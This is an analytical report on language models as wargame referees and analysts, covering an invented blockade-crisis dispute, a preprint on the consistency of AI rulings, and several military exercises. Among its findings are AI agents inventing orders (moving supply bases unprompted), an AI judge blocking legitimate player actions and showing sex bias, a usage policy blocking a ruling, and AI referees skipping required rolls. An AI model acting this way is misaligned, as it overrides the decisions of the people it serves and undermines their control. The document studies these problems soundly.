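Disputes from any of these sources can continue indefinitely if nobody has the job of settling them. Shekkizhar and colleagues propose "fallback arbitration" but didn't test it. They found less echoing between doctors and patients than between buyers and sellers, and suggest that the doctor's clear authority may help. This is weak support because the medical agents had no competing aims, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, echoed more in the medical conversations (30%) than in the sales conversations (11.5%).

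Someone outside the conversation can also restart it. In a classroom simulation run with *AgentDynEx*, a system for setting up and monitoring simulations, the professor agent failed to announce the homework and the students were stuck waiting. The system can "nudge" agents, for example by giving the professor a line to say. Another nudge moved a student from a café to the classroom. Moving a simulated student is harmless, but moving a human player's frigates in a wargame would override that player's decision.

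### A constructed exchange

The following invented exchange takes place in the blockade crisis, where people play Blue and language models play Red, Green and an analyst that works for the organisers. The three models share a message channel that Blue can't see. The analyst has instructions to flag unrealistic play. Red's persona describes its leader as "defiant but pragmatic", and its secret briefing adds that the army has nine days of fuel left. The software sends Red's move to the referee only when no objection is open.

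Red offers to let Blue's frigates inspect every tanker if Blue allows civilian fuel through. The analyst objects that Blue will find the army's fuel and seize it. So far the discussion is about the game, and a ruling could settle it. Red answers that some fuel is better than none, and the analyst replies that a defiant leader would never invite foreign officers aboard his ships.

They are now arguing about Red's character. Red points to the word "pragmatic". Its best argument is the nine days of fuel, but Green would see it, so Red makes general remarks about prudent leaders. The analyst, which has no access to Red's briefing, calls these remarks evasive. It adds that even a realistic offer would end the crisis before Blue had practised running a blockade.

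Green supports Red because it wants its grain ships to get through, and complains that an analyst should advise, not choose Red's moves. The analyst responds by quoting its instruction to flag unrealistic play. Red thanks Green and repeats its offer, and the analyst repeats its objection. All three agree that the discussion has become repetitive, but each proposes to move on only once the others accept its point.

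The deadline passes with the objection unresolved. The referee has received no move from Red, so control leaves everything where it was. Blue's players spent an hour on their orders and never learn that Red was ready to make a deal.

A rule for handling objections would have prevented this dispute. Any cell may object to a move once, and the player may answer once, privately to control if the answer is secret. After five minutes the move goes to the referee unless the game director stops it. Under this rule, Red could have told control about the fuel privately, and its offer would have gone ahead.

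| Rule | What it would have done here |
|---|---|
| A limit of 40 messages | Ended the talk, but left Red without a move |
| A stated role in every message | Made Red less likely to adopt the analyst's view, but given nobody a reason to stop |
| A more precise persona | Settled the argument about defiance, but not the one about Blue's practice |
| A named judge with no deadline | Ended the dispute only if the judge was paying attention |
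| One objection, one answer, and the move stands by default | Sent Red's offer to the referee within five minutes |

The default is the most important part of the rule, because play continues even if everyone ignores the dispute. A short exchange also leaves less time for echoing. The drawback is that some bad moves will get through. If Red suddenly threatened a nuclear strike, the director would have five minutes to notice, and the analyst's objection would at least be recorded for the later review. Human players who dispute a referee's ruling need a fuller right of appeal.

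### Logs that could test the account

A useful exercise log would include each cell's persona and secret briefing, every message with its timestamp, and the first draft and final version of each move. Researchers could then count the objections that shifted from the game to someone's role, and note how each dispute ended and whether the turn was completed. Comparing the drafts with the final moves would show when Red had given in.

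The software in *Thumb on the scale* records every ruling with the referee's reasoning, confidence and inputs. But the players' moves in the paper's test follow a fixed script, so no player can react to a ruling or argue about a role.

Researchers would also need to know how often people have such disputes, since human players accuse each other of playing out of character too. *Personas in Groups*, a preliminary study, compares language models with the players in 985 human games of Dungeons & Dragons, using measures of creativity and group cohesion. Counting role disputes in the same games would give a baseline.

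Testing the default rule would be even easier, because agents could play the blockade crisis many times with and without it. For example, if the rule cut the share of games with a lost turn from 20% to 5%, about 75 games with the rule and 75 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

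## A controlled test of AI referees

A referee's ruling on a disputed move settles little if the same referee might rule differently on a second reading. In *Thumb on the scale*, an October 2026 preprint, Daniel Epstein measured how often that happens. He had language models referee the same moves with the same dice rolls, several times and by several methods, and counted the results that changed. He found no earlier study that compared adjudication methods while keeping everything else fixed.

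Epstein works at Monash University in Melbourne and founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that designs and runs wargames. His preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it tests one of the consultancy's own exercises. He wrote it mainly for people who use AI to grade other AI systems' work. Like wargame referees, they often have to judge work that has no answer key.

### The same moves on the same dice

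The exercise is about the AI agents that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test in July 2026. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, each play six one-month turns. The exercise has three versions, which differ in the evidence of intent that the actors accept. Epstein used three sets of die rolls for each version, which makes nine games of 42 moves, or 378 moves in total.

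A script supplies each move, its claimed chance of success and a list of points for and against it. The referee answers with two numbers, a difficulty and a modifier. The software rolls a 20-sided die and adds the modifier, and the move passes if the total reaches the difficulty. The log contains every move and every roll, so Epstein could give the whole set to another referee and see which moves passed under that referee.

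He compared rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication with a panel. The rigid referee is a formula with no model. It calculates the difficulty by subtracting the claimed percentage from 100, dividing by 5 and adding 1. Its modifier is the number of points for the move minus the number against, capped at 3 either way, plus an adjustment for the player's resources. In the semi-rigid version, a model may adjust the formula's numbers if it gives reasons. In the free version, the model sets both numbers itself and treats the player's claimed odds as just another claim.

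Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each did both jobs. They served on the panel with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. Each of the four models ruled freely, without seeing the others' views, and the median of their rulings was used.

Unusually for a rulebook, the formula takes its odds from the player's own claims, whereas a naval table takes them from data about ships and weapons. Epstein acknowledges that this stretches the term "rigid". His scripted players can't exploit the formula, but a live player would soon learn to claim 95%, so an organiser who used it with people would need another source for the odds.

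### A roll of ten

In the paper's worked example, a player claims a 60% chance of success. The formula sets the difficulty at 9 and the modifier at 2. The die shows 10, and the modifier raises the total to 12, so the move succeeds. Gemini, refereeing without the formula, sets the difficulty at 12 and adds no modifier, so the same roll fails.

| | Formula | Gemini as free referee |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 9 | 12 |
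| Modifier | +2 | 0 |
| Lowest roll that passes | 7 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 70% | 45% |
| Result on a roll of 10 | Pass | Fail |

Of the 20 possible rolls, 14 would pass under the formula and 9 under Gemini. The chances of passing therefore differ by 25 percentage points, but the two referees produce different results only on rolls of 7 to 11. On the other 15 rolls, someone comparing results would not notice any disagreement.

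The same applies to all of Epstein's counts of changed results. If 5% of results change, the odds behind them may have changed on many more moves. Over many rolls, the share of changed results should roughly equal the average gap between the two referees' odds, and his figures fit this. Replacing Opus with Gemini as the free referee moved the odds by about 20 percentage points on average and changed 17.5% of the results.

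### Ruling twice on the same moves

On 22 October, six weeks after the first runs, Epstein had Opus and Gemini rule on the same moves again. The share of each referee's results that changed is that referee's noise floor. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, based on the variation among the nine games.

| Referee | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% (1.3 to 4.9) | 15.9% (12.6 to 18.9) |
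| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% (3.7 to 8.5) | 13.5% (10.8 to 16.4) |

About one result in seven therefore changed when a free referee ruled a second time. Opus was less stable under free adjudication in all nine games, and Gemini was less stable in six and equally stable in three. The models received the same information under both methods, so the difference comes from who sets the difficulty. Epstein expected a starting number to make the referee more consistent and mainly wanted to know by how much.

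With the same instructions, Gemini kept the formula's difficulty in 92.9% of its semi-rigid rulings and Opus in only 16.4%. Yet Opus was more stable, so the models did not become more stable simply by copying the formula.

Two features of the design could have raised the noise floors. Each referee sees its own earlier rulings in the game, so one early change can lead to others. The developers may also have updated their models during the six weeks, and Epstein didn't use dated versions. Model updates are a less likely explanation for Opus. Epstein started each Opus re-run twice by mistake, which gave him three runs to compare, two of them made at the same time. Every pair of free runs differed on at least 14.3% of results, including the simultaneous pair, even though those two runs had access to some of each other's rulings.

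Epstein left the models' randomness at its default settings. Turning it down might help, but evidence from ordinary AI grading suggests it wouldn't solve the problem. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, with randomness at its lowest setting. Rerunning the study's default setup changed 21.2% of the outcomes. With randomness also at its lowest setting, Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending partly on which model did the judging. An organiser therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured for another model or task applies to their own referee.

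A low noise floor isn't always a good sign. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, just 5.6% of outcomes changed on a second run. But the share of ties also rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so part of the stability may have come from declaring ties instead of picking winners. The rigid formula has a noise floor of zero, yet it uses whatever odds the player claims.

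### Replacing one model with another

When Epstein replaced Opus with Gemini, 7.7% of results changed under semi-rigid adjudication and 17.5% under free. Most of these changes would probably have happened without the switch, because results also vary when the same model repeats a ruling, and two models with identical tendencies would differ just as often. The higher rate under free adjudication therefore may not mean that free rulings depend much more on the choice of model.

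Subtracting the average of the two models' noise floors from their rate of disagreement removes this noise. Suppose that on one move with a fixed roll, the first model's ruling lets the move pass with probability *p* and the second's with probability *q*. If the runs are independent, the models disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and their noise floors are 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*). The subtraction leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only when the models have the same chance of passing the move.

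The floors averaged 4.4% under semi-rigid adjudication and 14.7% under free, so the excess was 3.3 and 2.8 points respectively. The excess is the average squared difference between the two models' chances of passing a move, so even 3 points can reflect large differences. The models might give opposite rulings every time on 3% of the moves (11 of the 378), or their chances of passing a move might differ by about 17 percentage points on every move. The totals aren't enough to distinguish between these cases.

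The models may not differ at all. When Epstein recalculated the result leaving out one game at a time, the margin of error included zero under both methods. The floor for Opus also comes from runs inside an agent program, which adds its own instructions and tools. The comparison with Gemini used plain requests to each model, so Epstein had to assume that Opus was equally noisy in both settings.

Epstein concludes that organisers should choose the method before the model. This is reasonable for these two models, since switching from free to semi-rigid lowered both noise floors by more than the difference between the models. But Ayyagari found a much wider gap between two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one set of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. An organiser choosing between those two would have good reason to choose the model first.

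### Forty changes and eight extra passes

The panel changed the results of 40 of the 378 moves, turning 24 failures under the formula into passes and 16 passes into failures. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the pass rate rose only from 71.7% (271 moves) under the formula to 73.8% (279) under the panel. Someone who compared only the pass rates would miss most of the changes and conclude that the panel was much the same referee, but slightly more generous.

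A pass rate is the share of moves that succeed, regardless of which side made them. Suppose that in the blockade crisis one referee rules that Blue's boarding parties succeed and Red's night convoy fails, and another rules the opposite. Both referees have passed one move out of two, but under the second, Red's army gets its fuel.

The cancellation was less complete for some of the single referees. The table derives the direction of the changes from Epstein's totals.

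| Referee | Failures turned into passes | Passes turned into failures | Net change in passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 24 | 16 | +8 |
| Opus, free | 28 | 19 | +9 |
| Gemini, free | 12 | 32 | −20 |
| Opus, semi-rigid | 3 | 16 | −13 |
| Gemini, semi-rigid | 13 | 5 | +8 |

Checking the pass rate would give some warning about Opus as a semi-rigid referee, because most of its changes went against the players, but almost none about the panel, because its changes largely cancelled out. Yorke found similar cancellation between two runs of one judge. Of the 105 outcomes that changed, 56 moved towards one of the models being compared and 49 towards the other, while the overall score moved by about a point.

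Epstein never re-ran the panel, so nobody knows how many of the 40 changes would appear again. For Opus and Gemini as free referees, their own noise could account for a little over half of their changes to the formula's results. A median of four opinions should be steadier than one. When Epstein removed one member at a time and recalculated the median, only 3.8% of results changed. But that test reuses the same rulings, so it leaves out the noise that new rulings would add.

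The way a panel combines its opinions also affects the outcome. On one move the four models set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6, which gave chances of success of 50%, 65%, 65% and 75%. The two models furthest apart on difficulty, at 11 and 17, agreed exactly on the chance of success. Epstein's first version took the median difficulty and the median modifier separately, and this gave a different ruling from the median chance on 307 of the 378 moves. Organisers who build a panel should therefore have its members vote on the chance of success.

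He had hoped that the panel would flag its own doubtful rulings. The members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement among the members was not a useful warning either, because the panel departed from the formula about as often when they were furthest apart (9 of 86 moves) as when they were closest (4 of 44).

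This result does not establish Epstein's conclusion that the spread fails to reveal where the panel is unstable, because a panel can depart from the formula and still give the same ruling every time. Only a re-run could show whether a divided panel is more likely to change its ruling. Until someone tries this, an organiser who wants a person to review the doubtful rulings can't rely on the panel to identify them.

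No model refused to rule in the main test. In an earlier pilot, one model's usage policy twice blocked a ruling on a move that seemed to involve biological risk. The model ruled on the third attempt, so the blocks would have stalled a live game only briefly.

### A finding that rests on fifteen rulings

The Long Game Project had published four findings from this exercise, and Epstein counted the rulings that each one depended on. One finding was that the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games. That finding depends on whether one particular move succeeded, and only 15 of the 378 rulings bear on it. Before testing other referees, Epstein checked that his method reproduced the original results of all nine games.

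| Referee | Games in which the work resumed, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 6 of 9 | Same by design |
| Opus, semi-rigid | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Gemini, semi-rigid | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Opus, free | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Gemini, free | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Panel | 9 of 9 | Not run |

The count changed every time a model ruled again, which is unsurprising. As an illustration, if each of the 15 rulings had an independent 15.9% chance of producing a different result, the chance of at least one change would be about 93% (1 − 0.841¹⁵). At the semi-rigid rate of 2.9%, it would be about 36%.

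Real rulings aren't independent. The same move recurs with different dice, the referee can see its earlier rulings, and some moves are closer calls than others. A changed ruling also doesn't always alter the finding, because some games contain more than one of the 15 rulings.

Another finding was that the actors adopted a condition on releasing future agents. It rests on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every referee's first run. In one re-run, with Gemini as a free referee, it held in only eight. Some of the 190 results almost certainly change on any re-run, since even if each had only a 2.9% chance of changing, the chance that all of them stay the same would be below 1%. The finding usually holds anyway because it depends on a running total crossing a threshold, and losing a few moves rarely matters unless the total is close to that threshold.

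Epstein suggests that organisers count the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about the referee's quality. A low count is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that a finding is fragile. A third finding rests on only 11 rulings, and no referee changed it by more than one game. He calls his rule a hypothesis drawn from four findings. When he changed a ruling, he kept later moves fixed. Live players would have reacted to the change, so the effect on a real game could be larger or smaller.

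### The adjudication statement

Epstein proposes that anyone publishing results that depend on an AI referee include an eight-item "adjudication statement". He filled one in for his own test, which shows how demanding the statement is.

| What to report | What he reports for his own test |
|---|---|
| The method, and how far the referee may depart from the rules | Rigid, semi-rigid, free and a panel |
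| The exact model, its settings and the software that calls it | Model names and software, but no record of versions or randomness settings |
| The referee's instructions and the order of the moves | One prompt per method, available on request, with moves in game order |
| How often different referees disagree | 7.7% semi-rigid and 17.5% free |
| The referee's share of the variation in results | About 7% of the variation in the odds comes from the method, the model and their combination |
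| A check by people | None yet |
| The number of rulings behind each finding | 190, 76, 15 and 11 |
| The noise floor | 2.9% to 6.1% semi-rigid, 13.5% to 15.9% free |

According to Epstein, organisers can fill in everything except the noise floor from records they already keep. Counting the rulings may take more work than he suggests. In his exercise, each finding corresponds to a specific event in the software, so a program could trace the rulings behind it. In a seminar-style wargame, where findings come from discussion, an analyst would have to trace them by hand.

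Measuring the noise floor takes at least one re-run. One may be enough for 378 rulings, but a wargame might have only 20. If the true floor were 10%, a single re-run of 20 independent rulings would show no changes about 12% of the time, and the organisers might wrongly report that the referee is perfectly stable. Ayyagari recommends at least five re-runs for AI judges. Extra runs are easy to add because the players don't have to return.

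Epstein also recommends using ordinary software for whatever it can check, such as how many frigates Blue has, and leaving only the rest to a model. If the model controls 15% of a total score, replacing it can change that score by at most 15%. But few wargames end in a single score, and even a small change can decide who crosses a threshold. Most organisers would probably find it more useful to count the rulings each finding depends on.

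### Steady rulings and right rulings

The test doesn't measure whether a ruling was correct. Epstein can count how often a free referee and the formula disagree, but can't determine which is right. The models assigned average chances of success ranging from 67% to 77%, while the players had claimed 58.5%. The models' estimates may have been too high, or the scripted players' claims too low.

Researchers can measure referees' accuracy where the rules give a definite answer. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on a horror role-playing game and found that the models waived about 9% of the required die rolls and hardly ever demanded an unnecessary one. Epstein's referees had a different task, but this result is a reason to suspect that they were generous too.

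The noise floors also need a human comparison. A retired naval officer who ruled on the same blockade twice, six weeks apart, would presumably change some rulings too. War on the Rocks has published the argument that AI in wargames should match the standard of human play, not perfection, and the same standard seems fair for referees. AI grading provides some indirect evidence. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), AI judges were 86% consistent with themselves at a high randomness setting, similar to the agreement among people in some earlier studies, but different AI judges agreed only 76% of the time.

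Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the moves without seeing the models' rulings. Their rulings would be the first evidence about which of the models' rulings are right, but with only 40 moves, any rate of agreement would have a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points. If the wargamers also ruled on each move twice, the results would show how often human referees rule differently on the same move, for little extra effort.

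Epstein also plans to repeat the test on a second exercise, which has 735 logged rulings. Until then, all the results come from one scenario, and its nine games share much of their text. An independent replication would be better, since his company could profit from wider use of these methods. Opus 5, one of the referees tested, belongs to the Claude family of models, which wrote the analysis programs and drafted the paper under his direction. Epstein discloses all of this and offers the logs on request, but he hasn't released the software that runs the exercise.

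### Referees with live players

Epstein's scripted players can't object to a ruling. The referee returns only a difficulty and a modifier, so it can't rewrite a move, and it could forbid one only by setting an impossible difficulty. The test shows that AI referees' rulings can be unstable, but it doesn't measure how often such a referee would override a person's decision.

*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs a simplified version of Dungeons & Dragons. One model tells the story. A second model, the judge, checks each action a player types against the rules and the story, and blocks it if it doesn't fit. All nine experienced players who tried the game had an action blocked. Six considered the rejections more or less legitimate, and three did not.

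The judge once refused to let a player shoot an arrow at a ghost, on the grounds that ghosts aren't physical. This was an override, but letting the player shoot and ruling that the arrow passed through the ghost would not have been.

In another case, the judge stopped a female character from exploring a dungeon alone but let a male character do it. Changing only the character's sex exposed this bias, which re-running the same ruling might not have done. Berlaimont and colleagues used much smaller and older models than Epstein did and had no human referee for comparison, so their results are better evidence that such overrides happen than of how common they are now.

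Epstein's software has an untested option that shows a player the referee's reasons and allows one reply before the die roll. With live players, researchers could count how many results change after a reply. They would have to subtract the results that change when the referee rules a second time without a reply. For example, if 25% of a free referee's results changed after players objected and 16% would have changed anyway, the objections would account for about nine percentage points.

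## Military exercises with automated rulings and analysis

In several recent military exercises, officers and instructors could object to the software's rulings, unlike in Epstein's test. How much their objections counted depended on how much authority the organisers gave the software. It could draft the write-up of a result that a person had chosen, recommend a result for a person to accept or change, or decide the result without anyone's approval.

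The exercises also used both language models and combat simulations. A language model reads the players' orders and writes a result, while a combat simulation calculates one from data about ships, aircraft and weapons, as RAND's Force Agent did. The language model can rule within minutes on any order in plain English, but it may get a missile's range wrong. Simulations are more reliable on ranges but need a course and speed for every ship before they can start.

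### Instructors decide, a model fills in the losses

The US Army War College, which teaches senior officers, had tried wargames with strict rules and found that students spent too much effort mastering the rules. It replaced them with Pacific Strategy, which three staff members described in the college's online journal, War Room, in September 2025. Student teams play the two sides in a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The first day covers six months of crisis, the second covers two months in two turns, and the third covers 72 hours of fighting in another two turns.

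At the end of each turn, each team gave a 30-minute briefing and handed in a map and a written plan, usually five to ten pages long. The instructors uploaded both sides' plans to a language model, along with course material, the scenario and each team's secret instructions. The model looked for places where the plans conflicted and recommended an outcome. It then wrote a timeline of events and an intelligence report for the students. But when the plans led to large-scale combat, the instructors decided the outcome and the model only estimated the losses.

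Even those estimates gave the model some influence. In one turn, it reported that China's northern landing had put about one amphibious brigade ashore at Taichung's port, at roughly 40% of its original strength. If the instructors had ruled only that the landing partly succeeded, the model chose the 40% figure, and the Chinese team had to plan its next turn around it. A figure of 70% would have left the team with three-quarters more troops there. The instructors reviewed every report before the students saw it and could change such figures, but they had little reason to question a plausible one.

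For this first trial, the instructors deliberately gave the model no criteria for its recommendations. Its recommendations were based on how a plan balanced risk against decisiveness, how well it combined different kinds of forces, and how well it used allies. The instructors noticed that these criteria resembled the college's curriculum, which they had uploaded. Such criteria suit a course, but a plan could score well by discussing allies at length even if it would land troops in the wrong place. Students also used language models to help write their plans, so the model was partly judging the output of similar models.

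This is free adjudication, the method Epstein's referees used when they changed about one result in seven on a second reading. The instructors don't mention asking for a second ruling on any turn.

Ask Sage, the government-supplied tool used at first, kept freezing and losing information, so every group switched to commercial models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often on an instructor's own subscription. The switch solved the freezing but worsened a security problem, because even a fictional war plan can reveal how American officers think. The models occasionally produced made-up facts, which the instructors edited out.

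The instructors also sometimes changed results that weren't wrong, because they wanted students to face a particular problem, such as having to spend resources on recovering a disabled ship. This is reasonable in a teaching game, but anyone using the same game to test a war plan would have to separate those changes from corrections of errors.

The instructors don't describe an actual dispute, but they remark that agreed facts would stop competitive students from "calling foul". Two questions that kept coming up were how far a carrier can travel in 72 hours and how much ammunition there is on Guam. The answer to the first depends on the carrier's speed, since it covers 1,440 nautical miles at 20 knots and 2,160 at 30. A referee who picks a speed without announcing it gives one side an advantage of up to 720 miles, and the other side has a fair complaint.

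### Nine turns in under three hours

The U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, used an AI agent as the referee on 12 November 2025, when two groups of 16 officers tested their plans for a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. The college had built the agent on Vantage, an Army data platform. The agent could consult the scenario, military doctrine and tables that gave missiles a 10% to 38% chance of destroying their targets. Two instructors and four students describe the day in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal.

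For each turn, the officers entered every unit's location, task and purpose in a fixed-format spreadsheet. An operator sent the rows to the agent with a short prompt. The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words, including a narrative, a table of losses, new positions, fuel stocks and any intelligence gained. The officers then met for 60 to 90 seconds to question and correct the ruling before the next turn.

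The tables constrain a language model less than they constrain a simulation, even though they make this look like rigid adjudication. A simulation applies its table every time, whereas a model has to look up the right row and calculate correctly. The students' training included writing prompts that told the model to use the missile tables. If Red fires 40 missiles, each with a 25% chance of a hit, the average is ten hits, so an officer who does the calculation would have reason to question a report of three.

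The officers found mistakes of this kind. They raised the enemy's lethality when the agent underestimated how densely enemy missiles would arrive, and they corrected loss estimates that were too optimistic. They had to remind the agent of the situation when the record outgrew its limit of 128,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). They also enforced a rule that supply bases could not move without an order, which suggests that the agent had been moving them by itself. If so, it was inventing orders, as Snow Globe's control agent did, and this was the closest that any of these exercises came to an AI override.

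The officers had the final say on the rulings, but they were also the players. In this kind of wargame a staff tests its own plan, so there was no opposing team to object if the staff removed a loss it disliked. To the officers' credit, the reported corrections mostly made Blue's task harder. In a contest between two teams, the organisers could hardly let one team edit the rulings.

The checks were also short. An officer would have to read more than 530 words a minute, about twice the usual speed, to finish even the shortest ruling (800 words) in 90 seconds. Unless the staff sections divided the text among themselves or started reading before they met, they were probably checking the loss table and trusting the rest.

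Speed was the main attraction. The two groups completed nine full turns and part of another in less than three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two. The instructors call this a fivefold increase. But they give nine as the total for both groups, so if the groups played separately, each averaged four and a half turns, about two to four and a half times as many as a group working by hand.

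The instructors also argue that the nine turns amounted to 900, because each included hundreds of random trials. Repeated trials give a better estimate of how one set of orders would turn out, but they don't add turns, because the officers still decided only once. The instructors don't say what software ran the trials, and a language model can write "25% losses, with a standard deviation of 5%" without having run any.

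In the sixth turn, the agent pointed out that a staging base was running short of fuel, which the officers in charge of supply hadn't noticed. This was useful analysis, and the agent needed no authority over rulings to provide it. The instructors also report that the groups using AI identified 40% more risks and alternatives than the others. They don't say who counted or whether that person knew which groups had used AI, and a group that plays more turns will meet more risks with or without AI.

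### A good story with the rules missing

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, held an experiment called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* on 28 November 2025. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the aim was to test language models as referees, players' assistants, faction leaders and scenario writers. The centre removed the officers from one phase of the experiment.

In the first phase, AI ran an entire game without people. The story was coherent, but the centre found "critical procedural failures". In the second, people played while AI helped with rulings, explained the rules and interpreted what the players wanted to do. It taught the rules well but was weak at applying them accurately. When the organisers put the rules into structured formats and repeated the cooperative game, the AI followed the rules much better and gave clearer rulings.

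An AI referee can give a coherent account of events even when it has failed to follow the game's procedures. For example, the referee might describe a tank breakthrough in vivid and consistent detail although the tanks ran out of fuel two turns earlier. A human player would notice the error only if they had kept track of the fuel themselves.

The invented rule "heavy vehicles move more slowly in mud unless they follow a road" doesn't specify which vehicles are heavy, how much they slow down, or whether a road with a destroyed bridge still counts. A structured version could add these details, perhaps as a form with one entry for each step.

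| Entry the referee must fill in | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit and type | 2nd Company, tanks |
| Fuel left | Yes, two turns |
| Terrain | Mud |
| Usable road | No, bridge destroyed |
| Squares allowed | 1 (instead of 3) |
| Result | Company stops one square short of the river |

Ordinary software can reject a form with the fuel entry blank, so a skipped step no longer goes unnoticed in the narrative. It can check whether the entry is true only if it also keeps the fuel record. The Command and General Staff College had used a similar remedy two weeks earlier, with a spreadsheet, map grid and answer templates. Its instructors reported that earlier attempts without such aids had lost track of the situation or unacceptably favoured Blue.

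The centre's account omits error counts, the model's name and the number of people who played. It also doesn't explain who settled disputed rulings when people were playing. Practice might explain some of the improvement, because the organisers and perhaps the players had already been through the cooperative game once. Another game under the old rules would have helped to separate the effect of practice from that of the rule change.

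Elsewhere in NATO, AI has mostly had supporting roles. The programme for the ITEC talk *Artificial Intelligence integration into strategic wargames in NATO HQ SACT* (2025) lists lessons on using language models to support human players and adjudicators. *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI*, from the Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence, describes a game in Slovenia in September 2025 where the organisers explored how a model called BortChat could support decisions. Magnuson (2026) reports that NATO has since used AI on a small scale to help organise one of its major exercises, and that its leaders want to use it more.

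### How a simulation can hold up a turn

The US Naval War College used language models only for analysis in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. Virtual Wizard, which is a set of simulation tools and not a language model, helped the referees work out whether each side could find and track some of the other's ships, but it caused a timing problem.

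Compton and colleagues explain that in the college's traditional games, referees and experts usually work out the results overnight. A simulation gives them more to do in that time. Suppose that in the blockade crisis the players finish at 8 p.m. and expect their next briefing at 7 a.m., which leaves 11 hours. The times below are invented.

| Overnight step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff turn each order into courses, speeds and numbers of missiles | 1 h 30 min |
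| The simulation runs | 4 h |
| It stops five times for someone to make a decision, such as whether a frigate should chase a contact | 1 h 40 min |
| Staff investigate surprising results | 1 h 30 min |
| Staff write a separate briefing for each cell | 1 h |
| Total | 9 h 40 min |

Everything is ready at 5.40 a.m., with more than an hour to spare. If someone then finds that a frigate was sailing at 3 knots instead of 30, the simulation has to run again. Even if the staff can reuse all their earlier decisions, the briefing won't be ready until 9.40, and every cell will have sat idle for 2 hours and 40 minutes.

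A second simulation makes this worse when it depends on the first. A supply model can't calculate how much fuel Blue needs until the combat model has shown which ships are still afloat. A supply model that takes two hours to run will make the briefing 40 minutes late even if nothing goes wrong. Compton and colleagues say future games might simulate missile fire, logistics, losses, air defence and information effects at the same time.

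In the example, a faster computer could shorten only the four hours of calculation, while people account for the other 5 hours and 40 minutes.

The organisers can instead run the simulation continuously, starting it before the players have finished their move. This removes the long pause that could overrun, but the simulation keeps reaching points that require a decision, perhaps while Blue's commander is asleep or in a meeting. The organisers must then either pause the game until the commander is available or let someone else decide.

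At Global 21, a few players on each side formed a "Battle Watch", which followed the fighting minute by minute and made tactical decisions within the limits of the orders their side had submitted. This kept the simulation moving and left the choices with players. However, analysts had to separate the Battle Watch's decisions from those of the commanders and their staffs. For example, if a Battle Watch officer sends a frigate after a decoy, the final report shouldn't attribute that mistake to the admiral.

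Compton and colleagues also warn that a simulation can shape the game. Designers may set the length of a turn to suit the computer, or make players' decisions fit the format the software accepts. For example, if a simulation can only switch a blockade on or off, Blue's order to stop only tankers closes the port to all ships before any referee has ruled on it.

The referees could step in while the simulation ran, so people still made the final decisions. Compton and colleagues describe the mismatch in timing as a problem that the Battle Watch managed, but don't say how often a turn ran late. They also report that the new tools needed more staff, expertise, computers and floor space.

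### Which decisions mattered

The language models at Global 21 were used in the analyst cell. The main one was part of the Multi-Agent Generative Engine (MAGE), which the Air Force Wargaming Institute developed. During play, the analysts uploaded game data, and MAGE helped identify findings relevant to the game's research questions.

Compton and colleagues conclude that such tools are improving but aren't yet good enough for the complexity of a wargame. The tools had trouble recognising important individual decisions, combining information from different sources and separating significant events from the background noise of combat.

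It is hard to identify which decisions shaped the outcome of an exercise. Suppose Blue's commander keeps one frigate in port for repairs on the second day, and on the fifth it is the only ship left to meet Red's convoy. The decision takes up one line in the day's orders, while the log of radar contacts runs to thousands of lines, so a summary of what fills most of the log would leave the decision out. To see why it matters, an analyst has to connect events three days apart and imagine what would have happened if the frigate had sailed.

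The organisers had a better way of noticing the problem than those of the other exercises, because they kept MAGE's findings apart from those of the human analysts and then compared the two sets. They give no figures for how many findings matched. Human analysts also miss things, so a finding that only MAGE produced could be either an error or a discovery. One way to tell would be to mix the two sets, remove the labels and ask the commanders which findings were true and important.

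MAGE made no rulings, so its mistakes couldn't affect events in the game. But an analyst that overlooks the decisive choice can still distort the findings, and a sponsor who reads only the report may never learn of the error.

### WarMatrix

The US Air Force has the largest ambitions for automated rulings. In November 2025 it asked industry to help move wargames to a "fully digitized and scientific approach", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*. It first used its new system, WarMatrix, at GE 26, a two-week game with more than 150 participants that ended on 27 March 2026.

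WarMatrix combines several kinds of software. In its *WarMatrix* slides, the U.S. Air Force promises "100% Engagement Adjudication", with results from AFSIM, a combat simulation. A separate language-model component called MAGE, probably the same system used in Global 21, is for research, planning and analysis. As described, the simulation determines who shoots down whom without input from the language model.

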